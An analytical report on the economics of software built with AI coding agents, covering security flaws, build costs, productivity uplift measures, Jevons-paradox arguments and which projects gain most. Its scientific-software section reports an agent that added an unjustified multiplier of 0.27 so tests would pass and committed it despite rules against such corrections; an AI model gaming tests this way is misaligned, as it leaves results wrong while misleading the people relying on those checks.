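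But the applications built with the paragraph used about twice as many outside libraries, roughly six instead of three. Reports of serious known flaws in those libraries, or in software they rely on, rose from 198 to 344, and someone has to track and install the fixes. Agents added login or session libraries to most of the applications that had no users to log in. The number of reports depended heavily on which libraries were used. Among the 79 applications written for Node.js (a system for running JavaScript on servers) that needed password storage or similar functions, 67 used at least one of three troublesome libraries or a close relative, and these had about five serious reports each. The 12 that used only alternatives had none. The comparison is small and Andročec made it after seeing the data, but naming the libraries in the request takes almost no effort.

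Sometimes the leak comes from a setting rather than the code. The security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items built with four popular tools, and that about 5,000 of them (1.3 percent) contained sensitive company data (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). Some tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting. Axios confirmed several cases, including one that exposed a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Two of the tool makers replied that a public application is not in itself a security flaw, and one said that the owners of two of the applications had made them public on purpose. Although a small share of the items held sensitive data, a firm that has such a leak bears its whole cost.

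The register should run inside the company's network, behind its existing login. Outsiders then cannot easily reach the register, so most flaws are much less dangerous, and it does not have to store passwords. The permission rules still need checking because employees can reach it.

### Software meant to be thrown away

Some programs need to work only once. Suppose the firm counts its equipment one weekend a year, and an agent builds a page on which two people scan labels and see what is missing. Describing and checking the page takes half a day, or $500. The firm runs it on a laptop and deletes it on Monday, so it needs no hosting, updates or support. If the firm kept it going for five years at the register's $600 a year, upkeep would cost $3,000, six times as much as building it. Having an agent build a new one every year would be slightly cheaper.

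Short-lived programs also take less care to build. Willison lists what good code needs, including tests that catch future mistakes, up-to-date documentation and a design that allows later changes. These matter little for a page that disappears on Monday, though it still has to count correctly. Willison suggests trying a prompt even when an idea seems not worth the time, since at worst you find out ten minutes later that it wasn't worth the tokens.

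The register is different because rebuilding it is expensive. Even if the firm kept the specification, a new version would take about one day of coding and three of review and release. That would cost $4,100, compared with $600 for a year's upkeep. The firm would also have to move the loan records to the new version without losing any. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects code to become more of an intermediate product that agents keep regenerating, with the specification as the lasting reference. Regenerating the register would save money only if review became much cheaper, because someone has to check every new build.

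A program's short life doesn't limit every cost. If the weekend count is wrong, the firm may replace cameras it still has, long after the program is gone. A program used for one afternoon can also leak data. And temporary programs tend to stay around. One of the exposed applications that Red Access found was for planning a couple's vacation in Belgium, and it included their hotel and dinner reservations. Deng and colleagues traced 50 flaws to code that the agent had marked as unfinished or temporary and never replaced, and 90 percent of those flaws were critical or high in severity. The savings from disposable software depend on someone deleting it and its data, and removing its access to other systems.

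### Whether better models will make repairs cheap

Some developers argue that untidy code matters little now, because next year's models will clean it up for almost nothing. Models have improved quickly, and AI tools already remove slightly more code smells than they add. Hao He and colleagues accept that future tools may solve the quality problems they measured. They also point out that complexity scores were designed for code that people write and read, and may overstate the problems in code that a machine can check.

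Other evidence suggests that better models will not be enough. In the repeated tasks that Deng and colleagues ran, the strongest model did no better on security than the middle one, although even stronger models have come out since. The problems that Liu and colleagues tracked lasted for months while the tools improved a great deal. It may only be that nobody asked a tool to fix them, but cheap repairs do not help if nobody requests them. Later repairs also cannot undo a data leak or identify which of the firm's loan records from last year are wrong. And as with the form field, the time people spend checking may make up most of the cost of a small repair.

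Waiting to fix a problem saves money only if the price of the repair falls by more than the problem costs in the meantime. Suppose a repair costs $1,000 today and $300 next year. An unused variable costs the firm practically nothing, so it can wait. A missing permission check with a 5 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss within the year has an expected cost of $5,000, so it should be fixed today. Waiting probably makes sense for most code smells, which are by far the largest group of problems, but not for security flaws or corrupted data.

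An experiment could help settle whether it is worth paying to clean up code that agents write. Researchers could take programs that agents built in 2025, have skilled developers clean up a random half, and then have current agents make the same series of changes to all of them. They would record the model charges, the hours people spent and the failures that followed. If the programs left as they were cost no more to change, regardless of size, there would be little reason to pay for tidy code in advance. If they cost more, researchers could repeat the test with each new generation of models to see whether the gap was closing.

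## How the decision to build changes when coding is cheap

The build threshold is the value a project must exceed to be worth its full cost. At $1,000 per developer-day, the equipment register had a threshold of $20,000 and a value of $12,000, so the firm did without it. If an agent makes coding and testing ten times faster, that work takes 1.1 days instead of 11, and everything else takes as long as before.

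| Work, in developer-days | By hand | Coding ten times faster | Coding free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specify | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Code and test | 11 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Review and release | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Upkeep | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Build threshold | $20,000 | $10,100 | $9,000 |

At $10,100 the register is worth building, because it leaves the firm $1,900 ahead. A smaller firm whose register would save only $8,000 should still not build one, however fast the coding gets, because the nine days of other work cost $9,000. The register would be worth building for that firm only if specification, review or upkeep became cheaper.

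The table follows a simple formula:

build threshold = cost of a developer-day × (other days + coding days ÷ speedup)

The $12,000 register needs coding to become about 3.7 times as fast to break even. That is well short of ten, but METR's estimates for its own staff went as low as 1.5. The $1,900 margin would also pay for less than two developer-days, so one awkward change to the staff directory could use it up. With Boehm's factor of 1.5 for a project with a written specification, the register could cost from about $6,700 to $15,200. On the best estimate, the firm should build the register, but it could easily lose money.

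A busy team also has to consider what else it could do with the time. The register now returns about $1,190 per developer-day, so it still has to wait if the team's least valuable current project returns $3,000 per developer-day. But the other projects have become cheaper too, so the team can finish more of them and then take on projects with lower returns.

### What projects now compete for

Cheap coding lowers the cost of some projects by a larger share than that of others, so it changes how projects rank. Here is the register compared with two other invented projects.

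| Project | Value | Coding days | Other days | Value per day, by hand | Value per day, coding ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment register | $12,000 | 11 | 9 | $600 | $1,190 |
| New overtime rule in payroll | $18,000 | 2 | 10 | $1,500 | $1,760 |
| Booking pages for customers | $48,000 | 30 | 10 | $1,200 | $3,690 |

The payroll rule used to rank first. It needs little code but a lot of care, so an agent hardly shortens the work. The booking pages were mostly coding, so they now take much less time and return twice as much per day of work as the payroll rule.

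Ranking by developer-days works as long as any developer can do any of the work. Often one senior person has to approve everything that goes live, and if that person's time is scarce, it makes more sense to rank projects by return per day of review. If the booking pages need six days of review and the payroll rule needs two, the booking pages return $8,000 per day of review and the payroll rule returns $9,000, so the payroll rule goes first again. A team that keeps ranking by total effort will fill the reviewer's queue with projects that need little work overall but a lot of review.

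A developer's estimate leaves out the time other people spend learning to use the program. If 60 employees each take 20 minutes to learn the register, they spend 20 hours on it, more than twice the time the coding now takes. Programs for the public also compete for attention with everything else on a phone, and Demirer and colleagues found no rise in the total use of new apps as their number grew.

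Writers on software mostly agree that when coding is cheap, the main constraint becomes judgment about what to build. Kent Beck, the programmer best known for Extreme Programming, argued in a September 2025 newsletter that the hard parts would be deciding what is worth building and making many cheap programs work together. Addy Osmani, in *The Efficiency Paradox*, expects the limit to move from the capacity to build to imagination, taste and judgment. Neither offers measurements, but the register's budget fits their view, since coding has fallen from 55 percent of its cost to 11 percent.

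### Trying an idea instead of debating it

Someone at the firm suggests a calendar in which staff can reserve equipment weeks ahead. It would be worth $30,000 if people used it and nothing if they kept phoning the storeroom. The firm thinks there is a one in four chance that they would use it. The firm can build the full calendar straight away, or build a rough version first and finish it only if people use it.

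| | By hand | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rough version | $6,000 | $500 |
| Cost of the finished calendar | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected result of building it straight away | −$12,500 | −$2,500 |
| Expected result of trying it first | −$3,500 | +$4,500 |

The last figure is a quarter of the $20,000 profit from a successful calendar, minus the $500 for the rough version. A trial is worth running when the chance of success times the profit from success is larger than the cost of the trial. When the rough version took six days, dropping the idea in a meeting was the right decision. Now an hour's meeting of five people, at developers' rates, costs $625, more than the trial, and doesn't show whether staff would use the calendar.

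According to Lightspark's blog, finding out whether an idea works costs about as much as lunch, but running something safely and reliably can still cost a lot. The firm therefore has to treat the rough version as a test and decide separately whether to build the finished calendar. The trial's result can also feed into a prioritization score such as RICE. McBride's sample project scored 800 with 50 percent confidence, and a successful trial that raised confidence to 100 percent would double that score.

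A trial helps only if it tests what people disagree about. A rough calendar can show whether storekeepers find the screens convenient, but it gives little evidence of whether they will still use the calendar in a year. No prototype could have settled whether the student daughter in the housing-benefit case belonged to the household.

Falling coding costs can also tempt firms to delay building, an effect Beck compares to deflation. For the register, a year's delay gives up $2,400 in savings and avoids $600 in upkeep, a net loss of $1,800. When coding took 11 days, waiting for it to become ten times faster would have saved $9,900, so a patient firm would have waited. Now coding costs $1,100, so even if it became free, the saving would not cover the $1,800 lost by waiting a year. Waiting makes sense only if the firm expects review or specification to become much cheaper as well.

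### Three measures of uplift

The register also shows why it is hard to say how much more productive AI has made someone. The firm gained $1,900 when an agent did 11 days of coding in 1.1 days. It did not save almost ten days, because it would never have spent 11 days on that work.

In a note from May 2026, METR separates three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks takes the work someone did in a typical day before AI and divides the time it took then by the time it takes now. Uplift on new tasks does the same division for the work the person chooses once AI is available. Uplift in value divides the value of the person's work with AI by its value without AI. Under some simplifying assumptions,

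uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents, and the engineer still spends four hours a day on each kind of work.

| | Documents | Pull requests | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Ratio |
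|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old day's work | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| New day's work | 4 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 1.50 |

The uplift in value must lie between 1.33 and 1.5. With AI, the engineer could keep the old mix of work and produce a third more of everything in eight hours. An engineer who chooses a different mix must find it at least as valuable, so the gain is at least a third. Without AI, the engineer could produce all of the new day's work in 12 hours, or a mix they liked better. The new day's work is therefore worth no more than the best that 12 hours without AI could produce, which is worth 1.5 times the best that eight could.

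The true figure depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. In METR's example, the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so it rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

The three measures are close together here because AI only doubled the speed of one task. In METR's more extreme case, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The uplift is then 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks. So the choice of which tasks to time matters more as agents improve.

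The argument comes from the theory of price indexes, where the measured rise in the cost of living depends on whether economists price last year's shopping basket or this year's. It assumes that people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task, which the developers in METR's first trial did not know. People also use agents on unsuitable tasks to learn how they work. METR notes that such behavior could reverse the order of the measures in practice.

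### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task a Cadillac task when a person does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved would imply. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* by the METR economist Tom Cunningham (2026), who thinks LLMs have mostly worked like a car dealer who cuts the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, and much less like one who cuts the price of every car. Someone who was going to buy a Toyota anyway gets a nicer car, but gains less than the Cadillac's old price.

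In Cunningham's example, five minutes a day with ChatGPT might produce literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. Counting these as eight extra hours of work would overstate the gain, because nobody was spending eight hours a day on literature reviews before. In Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, one of the two economists describes building personal apps with Claude Code, starting once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in a single attempt. Months of work now take minutes. Earlier tools had also made coding easier, but not enough to make the apps worth the effort, and the two economists take that as evidence that the apps were never worth very much.

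The same reasoning applies to a firm's list of rejected projects. Suppose a firm has 40 possible programs that each cost $20,000 by hand and $10,100 with an agent. Ten are worth more than $20,000, so the firm would have built them anyway. The other 30 have values spread evenly between the two costs, so the firm now builds them too.

| Way of counting the gain | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old projects only | 10 × $9,900 | $99,000 |
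| Actual gain | 10 × $9,900 + 30 × $4,950 | $247,500 |
| All projects at their old cost | 40 × $9,900 | $396,000 |

Each of the ten old projects saves the full $9,900. A newly built project gains only its value minus its $10,100 cost, an average of $4,950 here. Cunningham and Whitfill draw the actual gain as an area under a demand curve and the other two figures as rectangles, one too small and one too large. If all 30 new projects had been worth only a little more than $10,100, the actual gain would have been only slightly above $99,000, and counting a $9,900 saving on all 40 projects would have overstated it about fourfold.

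The old cost still limits the gain, but when a firm skipped projects for lack of developers, that cost has to include the work those projects would have displaced. A team whose other work returned $3,000 per developer-day would have turned down a 20-day program worth $50,000, because it would have displaced $60,000 of other work. Building that program now for $10,100 gains nearly $40,000, provided the team has the time. A firm with many such projects waiting gains far more from agents than one that had already built everything worth more than the wages needed to build it.

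### What workers report and what repositories show

METR tried to measure speed and value separately in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On the three questions about value, the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One of those questions asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them.

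Cadillac tasks would produce a larger gain in speed than in value, and METR was surprised that the gap was not wider. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a 40-hour week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The website alone makes the whole week look 3.9 times as productive, even if it has little value.

The sizes of these gains are much less certain than their ranking. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge their own speed, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected 2.5 times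 by March 2027.

Epoch AI studied 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into the public code of its agent Codex between April 2025 and June 2026, and focused on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long each pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI added up each contributor's estimated hours for each day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more of unaided work | 24 hours or more |
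|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the spring of 2026, about 8 percent of days produced work that would have taken a person more than 24 hours by hand, up from about 1 percent in late 2025. That comparison is more reliable than one with the first quarter, which has data for only 101 days. Even in the latest quarter, three in four days produced less than 12 hours' worth of unaided work.

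These hours are an upper bound on the time AI saved, because Epoch AI measures uplift on new tasks. A change that would have taken 30 hours by hand counts as 30 hours, although without AI the engineers might have made a simpler change or none at all. The estimates are also rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. The people who build Codex are also probably among the best placed to benefit from it.

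### Whether cheaper software means much more of it

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. This is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. Willison (2024) considered whether the same could happen with software. If the price of writing code fell far enough, demand for custom software might grow so much that firms would want more engineers.

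Almost any fall in the price of building software will lead people to build more of it, but they will spend more on it in total only if demand responds strongly to the price. People who apply the paradox to software often treat these two claims as one. The usual measure of the response is *elasticity*, the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1 percent. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives that in the market for AI computing, total spending rises as the price falls only if the elasticity is greater than one.

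In Alderson's spreadsheet example, a quote falls from $50,000 to $5,000. A client that spent $100,000 on two such jobs would have to order more than 20 at the new price to spend more. Alderson thinks organizations have enough such spreadsheets to make this likely, and points out that electric lighting led people to use far more artificial light than they had with candles and gas.

The argument works only if the price of finished software falls along with the price of code. The register's cost has roughly halved, so the number of registers and similar programs would have to more than double for firms' total spending on them to rise. With Alderson's tenfold fall, the number of jobs would have to grow more than tenfold, but far more jobs would also become affordable.

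There also have to be enough unbuilt projects worth something between the new price and the old one. Nobody has counted them, so supporters of the argument rely on history. Osmani cites coal, computing and cloud infrastructure as cases where greater efficiency revealed demand that nobody had been able to afford to meet. These cases fit the argument, but farming does not. It also became much more productive, but people can eat only so much, so the share of workers on farms collapsed. The dispute is over whether demand for software will grow like demand for computing or level off like demand for food, and these examples cannot settle it.

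Even where such projects exist, obstacles other than price may hold them back. Rutt, in *Jevons’ Paradox and the Fate of Software Developers*, describes a manufacturer with 50 employees that has no custom software because nobody there can say what it should do, manage the work or deal with it when it breaks. A hospital may keep its paper forms because of regulation, resistant staff and the difficulty of connecting its systems. Cheaper code does little to solve these problems. Rutt also gives the counterargument that the ability to take on new software depends partly on its cost. A manufacturer that can get a program for $5,000 may find it worthwhile to have someone learn to specify one, and an agent can help by asking the questions a consultant would ask.

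The claim about engineers also assumes that the extra software takes up enough of their time. If a register takes 10.1 days instead of 20, firms must build about twice as many to keep the same number of developers busy. If agents also took over most of the review and upkeep, firms would have to build several times as many. Beck contrasts the Jevons effect with simple substitution, in which firms need fewer programmers because machines do the work, and advises readers to prepare for both. Schieferdecker says one cannot tell from productivity figures alone how much total demand will grow.

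### New packages, pushes and projects

We can at least use public records to test the weaker claim that people are making more software. Malo and colleagues collected several counts and compared how fast they grew before and after February 2025, when coding agents began to arrive. Packages are reusable code that developers publish for others. PyPI is the public registry for Python packages, and crates.io is the one for Rust. Show HN is the label for posts on the forum Hacker News in which people present something they have made.

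| Measure | Before ChatGPT | ChatGPT, before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in new PyPI packages | 26% | 1% | 23% |
| Yearly growth in new crates.io packages | 39% | 19% | 123% |

| Measure | Earlier | Recent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in code pushes on GitHub | 15% on average | 80% in early 2026 |
| Show HN posts per month | 823 in early 2022 | 3,846 over the past year |

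Pushes (uploads of code changes to a shared repository) grew in 99 percent of the 184 economies that GitHub tracks, and the number of new public repositories rose by 67 percent over the previous 12 months.

Growth accelerated most clearly on crates.io, the Rust registry. PyPI has only returned to its pace before ChatGPT, so its recovery is weak evidence for a large increase in new software. Malo and colleagues tried to remove throwaway entries, for example by counting only PyPI projects that published another release within 90 days, and growth still sped up. They also tested each month from August 2024 to August 2025 as the turning point. Growth accelerated whichever month they chose, but the best fit was August 2024 for PyPI, six months before the agents arrived, and August 2025 for crates.io. Spam, changes in registry rules and the growing number of developers could explain part of the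 rise.

GitHub's totals have climbed even faster since then. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's annual report, describes record numbers of commits and pushes. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose from 17 percent in March to more than 40 percent in September. About 110 million pull requests began that way in September, roughly six times as many as in March. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that monthly commits rose sixfold within a year, to 7.4 billion.

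These totals reflect agents' activity more than the amount of finished software. An agent can save its work as a commit after every small step, so one program may now take many more commits than it used to. The totals are also hard to compare over time. A sixfold rise to 7.4 billion commits a month implies more than a billion a month a year earlier, but GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* gives 986 million for a whole year, so the two figures must count different things.

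Show HN posts measure what the Jevons argument predicts more directly, because a person needs something to show. They have increased almost fivefold, and their share of all posts on the forum has risen from 3.3 to 12.9 percent. But most of the people who post them are developers and enthusiasts, who could already build things and now do so more often. Most of Alderson's spreadsheets belong to people who don't use Hacker News, and if one of those spreadsheets has become an application on a company server, none of these counts includes it.

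The best public evidence Malo and colleagues collected on the stronger claim, that firms will want more developers' time, is about jobs. Their index of US job postings for software developers, set at 100 in early 2020, fell from 234 in February 2022 to 143 when ChatGPT appeared and to 78 in October 2026. Most of the fall therefore came before anyone had a coding agent. Postings have risen by 16 percent since January 2025, while GitHub pushes have grown several times as fast.

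## Which kinds of software gain most and least

If an agent makes coding ten times faster, the cost of the firm's booking pages falls by about two thirds, while the cost of its new payroll rule falls by only 15 percent. The difference comes from how much of each project is coding:

share of cost saved = coding's share of the cost × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

Coding takes 30 of the 40 days for the booking pages, so saving 90 percent of the coding saves the firm 0.75 × 0.9, or 67.5 percent, of the total. Coding takes only 2 of the 12 days for the payroll rule. A kind of software therefore gains little if it needs a lot of work besides coding, or if agents don't speed up its coding much.

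### Six properties that predict the gain

Six properties of a project largely determine how much other work it needs and how much an agent can speed up the coding.

| Property | Question to ask | What an unfavorable answer costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | Can someone state the correct result in advance? | Discussion, and rebuilding whatever the agent misunderstood |
| Checking | How cheaply can someone tell whether the result is correct? | Time for testing and review |
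| Age | Is this a new project or a change to an existing codebase? | Finding where the change belongs and keeping everything else working |
| Connections | How many other systems does it have to work with? | Access, setup and tests for every connection |
| Failure | How much would a mistake cost? | The losses, and the extra checking to avoid them |
| User | Will the person who builds it also use it? | Finding out what other people need and getting them to use it |

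A project can be easy to check but hard to describe exactly, or the reverse. A shop owner can't say in advance what a good home page looks like, but can look at ten versions from an agent and pick one in five minutes. An engineer can state exactly how to calculate the load on a bridge, but may need days to confirm that a program does it correctly. Quick checking can make up for a vague description because it is easy to try again, while an exact description helps less when checking is slow.

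The number of connections between software systems can grow faster than the number of systems. If every system exchanges data with every other, n systems have n(n − 1)/2 connections, so three systems have 3 and eight have 28. Few organizations need all of them, but any connection can break when the system on either side changes.

The cost of failure determines how much checking is worthwhile. A two-day review that costs $2,000 and has a 5 percent chance of catching a serious mistake is worthwhile only if that mistake would cost more than $40,000. A payment system needs such a review, but the equipment register doesn't.

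People who build software for themselves know what their description of it left out, and they notice wrong results in their ordinary work. They also don't have to persuade anyone else to use the program.

*Agentic Agile-V*, a 2026 paper on engineering with agents, compares productivity studies that disagree and arrives at a similar list of properties, including the type of task, the complexity of the codebase, test coverage and the cost of verification. Few studies directly test a single property. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which gives agents several rounds of requests on the same project, tasks with written specification files scored about 2.4 times as high as exploratory and contractual tasks. That fits the argument about exactness, but only four of the 26 tasks had such files. The properties often occur together. A bank's core system is old, has many connections and is dangerous to break,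 so comparing it with a weekend project doesn't show which property matters most.

### Scripts and internal tools

Suppose a storekeeper wants to rename 400 photos of equipment by serial number. The storekeeper knows the right result and can check it by opening the folder. The script doesn't connect to any other system, and a mistake does little harm if the storekeeper keeps a copy of the photos. All six properties are favorable, so almost all the work is coding.

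Much of the software that organizations build for themselves is of this kind. The 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, included 13,338 respondents who build software in-house. According to Malo and colleagues, 77.3 percent of them build small scripts and 63.0 percent build internal tools for their team, while only 18.6 percent said they were replacing products from paid vendors. The respondents were developers who chose to take part. The survey also doesn't measure how much agents helped, since people wrote scripts long before agents existed.

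More direct evidence comes from a survey in *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on agents. Of the 44 respondents who described work they had done in the past month only because the agent existed, just one said it would have happened anyway, more slowly. Among the 74 who named the agent's main value, 31 percent said speed on their usual tasks, 30 percent said work in unfamiliar code, fields or technologies, and 24 percent said exploration and a wider range of tasks worth trying.

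These answers suggest that agents lead people to do work they used to put off. They are weaker evidence of how much that work is worth, since some of it is probably Cadillac tasks, and respondents said that part of their agent use produced nothing valuable.

For a script that someone uses once, the main work left is a few minutes of describing what it should do and checking the result. A team tool takes more work because someone has to be responsible for it after its builder leaves.

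### Prototypes and small web applications

A prototype, such as the firm's rough equipment calendar, can start from a vague description because its purpose is to find out what people want. Users can judge it by trying it, and a failure does little harm as long as the prototype holds no real data.

The high scores on Vibe Code Bench are strong evidence that agents can build small web applications. But the benchmark provides ready-to-use email and payment services, so it leaves out much of the work of connecting an application to other systems.

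A mistake does much more harm once strangers can reach the application, even if the code stays the same. Deng and colleagues found confirmed security flaws in about nine in ten of the live applications they examined. Most of the remaining cost of an application that will stay online is therefore in securing and finishing it.

### An agent-built compiler and the Craft suite

People can specify compilers exactly, as they can form-like programs. A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into instructions that a computer can run. C has a published standard, and the correct behavior of many C programs is known.

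*Physics Is All You Need* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 16 agents work in parallel over 2,000 sessions to build a C compiler, which can build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A compiler is much harder to write than a loan register, but a computer can do most of the checking for both. Agents can run thousands of test programs and compare the output with the expected results without waiting for a person.

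A new C compiler has little commercial value, however, because good ones are already free. This problem is common with the software that is easiest to check, because its builders can reliably compare it with something similar that already exists.

The Craft suite, a set of open-source programs modeled on well-known commercial products, is an example of software that is harder to check. Between September 30 and October 7, 2026, its makers created public repositories for 12 applications, including counterparts to Adobe Photoshop, Microsoft Word and AutoCAD. After 12 days of public development, Malo and colleagues counted 2,633,601 lines of code and 30,928 test functions. At least 61 percent of the commits credited an AI. Some of the code is older than its public repository, so the suite took somewhat longer than 12 days to build.

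The 12 programs average about 219,000 lines. By Boehm's formula for small teams, a program of that size would take 3.2 × 219^1.05, or about 920 person-months, so all 12 would take about 920 person-years. But in their own roadmaps, the makers called nine of the programs alpha and three pre-alpha, and rated them a median of 50 percent ready for real work.

The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tested the programs in mid-October and concluded that most professionals could not yet rely on them. The image editor, PhotoCraft, handled basic and moderate work but struggled with complex Photoshop files. The drawing program, VectorCraft, was good enough for ordinary jobs. The programs for motion graphics and page layout had many of the familiar commands but still failed at important professional tasks. The developers first rated PhotoCraft by how many of Photoshop's features it included.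 When they instead rated how ready it was for real work, their estimate dropped to about 45 percent.

The suite has since grown to 17 applications, including ones for animation and 3D painting, according to the makers' website, ArtCraft's *Capable open source tools*. The site still labels PhotoCraft "early alpha" and VectorCraft "in development", so the range has expanded faster than the original programs have matured.

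Anyone with a copy of Photoshop can try a command and see fairly exactly what PhotoCraft should do, but checking every combination of commands and files takes far more work. A brush may draw the right line but respond too slowly, and an exported file may open correctly but lose the layers someone needs for editing. PhotoCraft's 30,928 test functions can catch only the problems that their writers, human or AI, thought of. More than 2,000 people outside the project have reported issues, and finding the remaining faults probably depends on users like them.

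Having half of a suite ready in less than two weeks is still remarkable. The other half may take longer, because the developers started with the visible features, which are the easiest to check.

### Scientific software

Scientific programs often have exact formulas and good tests, yet an agent can write a wrong program that passes them. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised Claude Code for 12 working days as it built CLAX-PT, a module of about 2,100 lines that predicts how galaxies cluster. Errors of even 1 percent in such predictions can bias scientists' estimates of the basic properties of the universe. Tests could compare the agent's results with those of CLASS-PT, an established program that already did the calculation.

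Nguyen recorded 15 problems over 57 sessions. The agent solved ten alone, such as numbers stored in the wrong order and a grid with the wrong spacing, because the tests showed a clear difference that it could trace. It solved two more after Nguyen noticed that some results were the wrong size.

The other three problems needed a physicist's judgment. The agent adjusted coefficients for 33 sessions in a design that treated one physical effect as equal in all directions, although the effect depends on the angle to the observer's line of sight. Each fix improved one result and made another worse, and errors in six outputs ranged from 8 to 86 percent. Nguyen asked the agent to reconsider whether the design could represent the physics at all, but the agent kept it. When Nguyen named the missing effect, the agent rebuilt that part in one session, and the errors fell to 1 to 2 percent.

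Two outputs still failed the tests. The agent added a multiplier to the formula, tried values between 0 and 1, and found that 0.27 brought all nine outputs within 1 percent of the reference. It then committed the change. Nguyen asked what 0.27 corresponded to in the theory. It had no theoretical basis, and although it worked for the set of cosmological values used in those tests, it would have given wrong predictions for any other.

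The same mistake is easier to see in payroll. Suppose a test employee should receive $2,027, but the program calculates $2,000. Adding $27 to the formula would make the test pass but leave everyone else's pay wrong. In Nguyen's case, the written rules already banned such corrections, but the agent treated 0.27 as an ordinary parameter. The correct fix took three lines and needed no tuned number.

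Nguyen concludes that the rules for supervising the agent mattered more than the model's ability. One project with one supervisor can't really show this, because nobody repeated the work with a stronger model or different rules, and Nguyen acknowledges that another agent might have found the right design unprompted. The case also doesn't show how much time the agent saved, because there is no estimate of how long the module would have taken by hand.

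Newer agents can still make similar mistakes. In one task from *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of complete physics research projects, agents found several candidate solutions but couldn't tell which were physically relevant. In another, they set up one of the physical conditions wrongly. The main remaining cost of scientific software is therefore the time of someone who knows whether a result makes sense. A scientist who supervises the agent on a program they need already has that knowledge, but their hours are still expensive.

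### Whether agents help only with new projects

Many developers say that coding agents are impressive on new projects but of little use in old ones. The best-known numbers come from *Does AI Actually Boost Developer Productivity* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025), a conference talk that presented Stanford University data on more than 100,000 engineers at over 600 companies. The data came mostly from private repositories.

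As in METR's first trial, developers judged their own productivity poorly. The Stanford group asked 43 engineers to rate themselves against others, and the engineers were off by about 30 percentile points. The group had panels of 10 to 15 experts assess code changes, then built a model to imitate the panels' ratings. The group also counted rework, meaning changes to code that developers had written recently. AI raised apparent output by 30 to 40 percent on average, but the gain was 15 to 20 percent after accounting for rework.

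*Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025), a set of slides from a later conference, describes a company whose results show why the correction matters. After the company adopted AI, its pull requests rose 14 percent and rework increased 2.6-fold, but its useful output, as measured by the model, rose only 1 percent.

Denisov-Blanch split the gains by project and task, using 136 teams at 27 companies:

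| | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects | 30–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing codebases | 15–20% | 0–10% |

These are rough guidelines, and the ranges in the slides differ slightly. Some teams became up to 20 percent less productive. Denisov-Blanch also showed a curve in which gains shrink as codebases grow, but called it illustrative.

The table supports part of what developers say, since simple tasks gained about twice as much in new projects as in old ones. But simple tasks in old projects gained more than complex tasks in new ones, so the difficulty of the task mattered at least as much as the age of the project.

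The Stanford percentages are out of date because the data run only to the first quarter of 2025, when coding agents had barely arrived. No later study seems to have repeated the same breakdown with current agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, found that no study had compared generations of models while keeping developers' experience and task complexity the same.

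Later studies still find that AI helps more with new projects. At the company that ordered its engineers to double their pull requests, AI raised output much more in newer repositories than in older ones, and the data are recent enough to include current kinds of agents.

Agents can also do useful work in existing programs. SWE-bench consists entirely of repairs to such programs, and the best models now solve nearly all of its human-checked problems. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues counted 9,428 pull requests from agents in established Python projects, and maintainers accepted 77 percent of them. Acceptance ranged from 38 percent for Devin to 90 percent for OpenAI's Codex, though people may have given the tools different kinds of work. Narrow, clearly defined changes generally did better than those that required a wide understanding of the project. An accepted change hasn't necessarily saved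 time, however.

METR's follow-up trial also supports this, although its estimates of the time saved are small and uncertain. Using assumptions that deliberately favored large gains, TFD estimated that accounting for the tasks missing from that trial would raise the overall speedup from 6 percent to about 20 percent.

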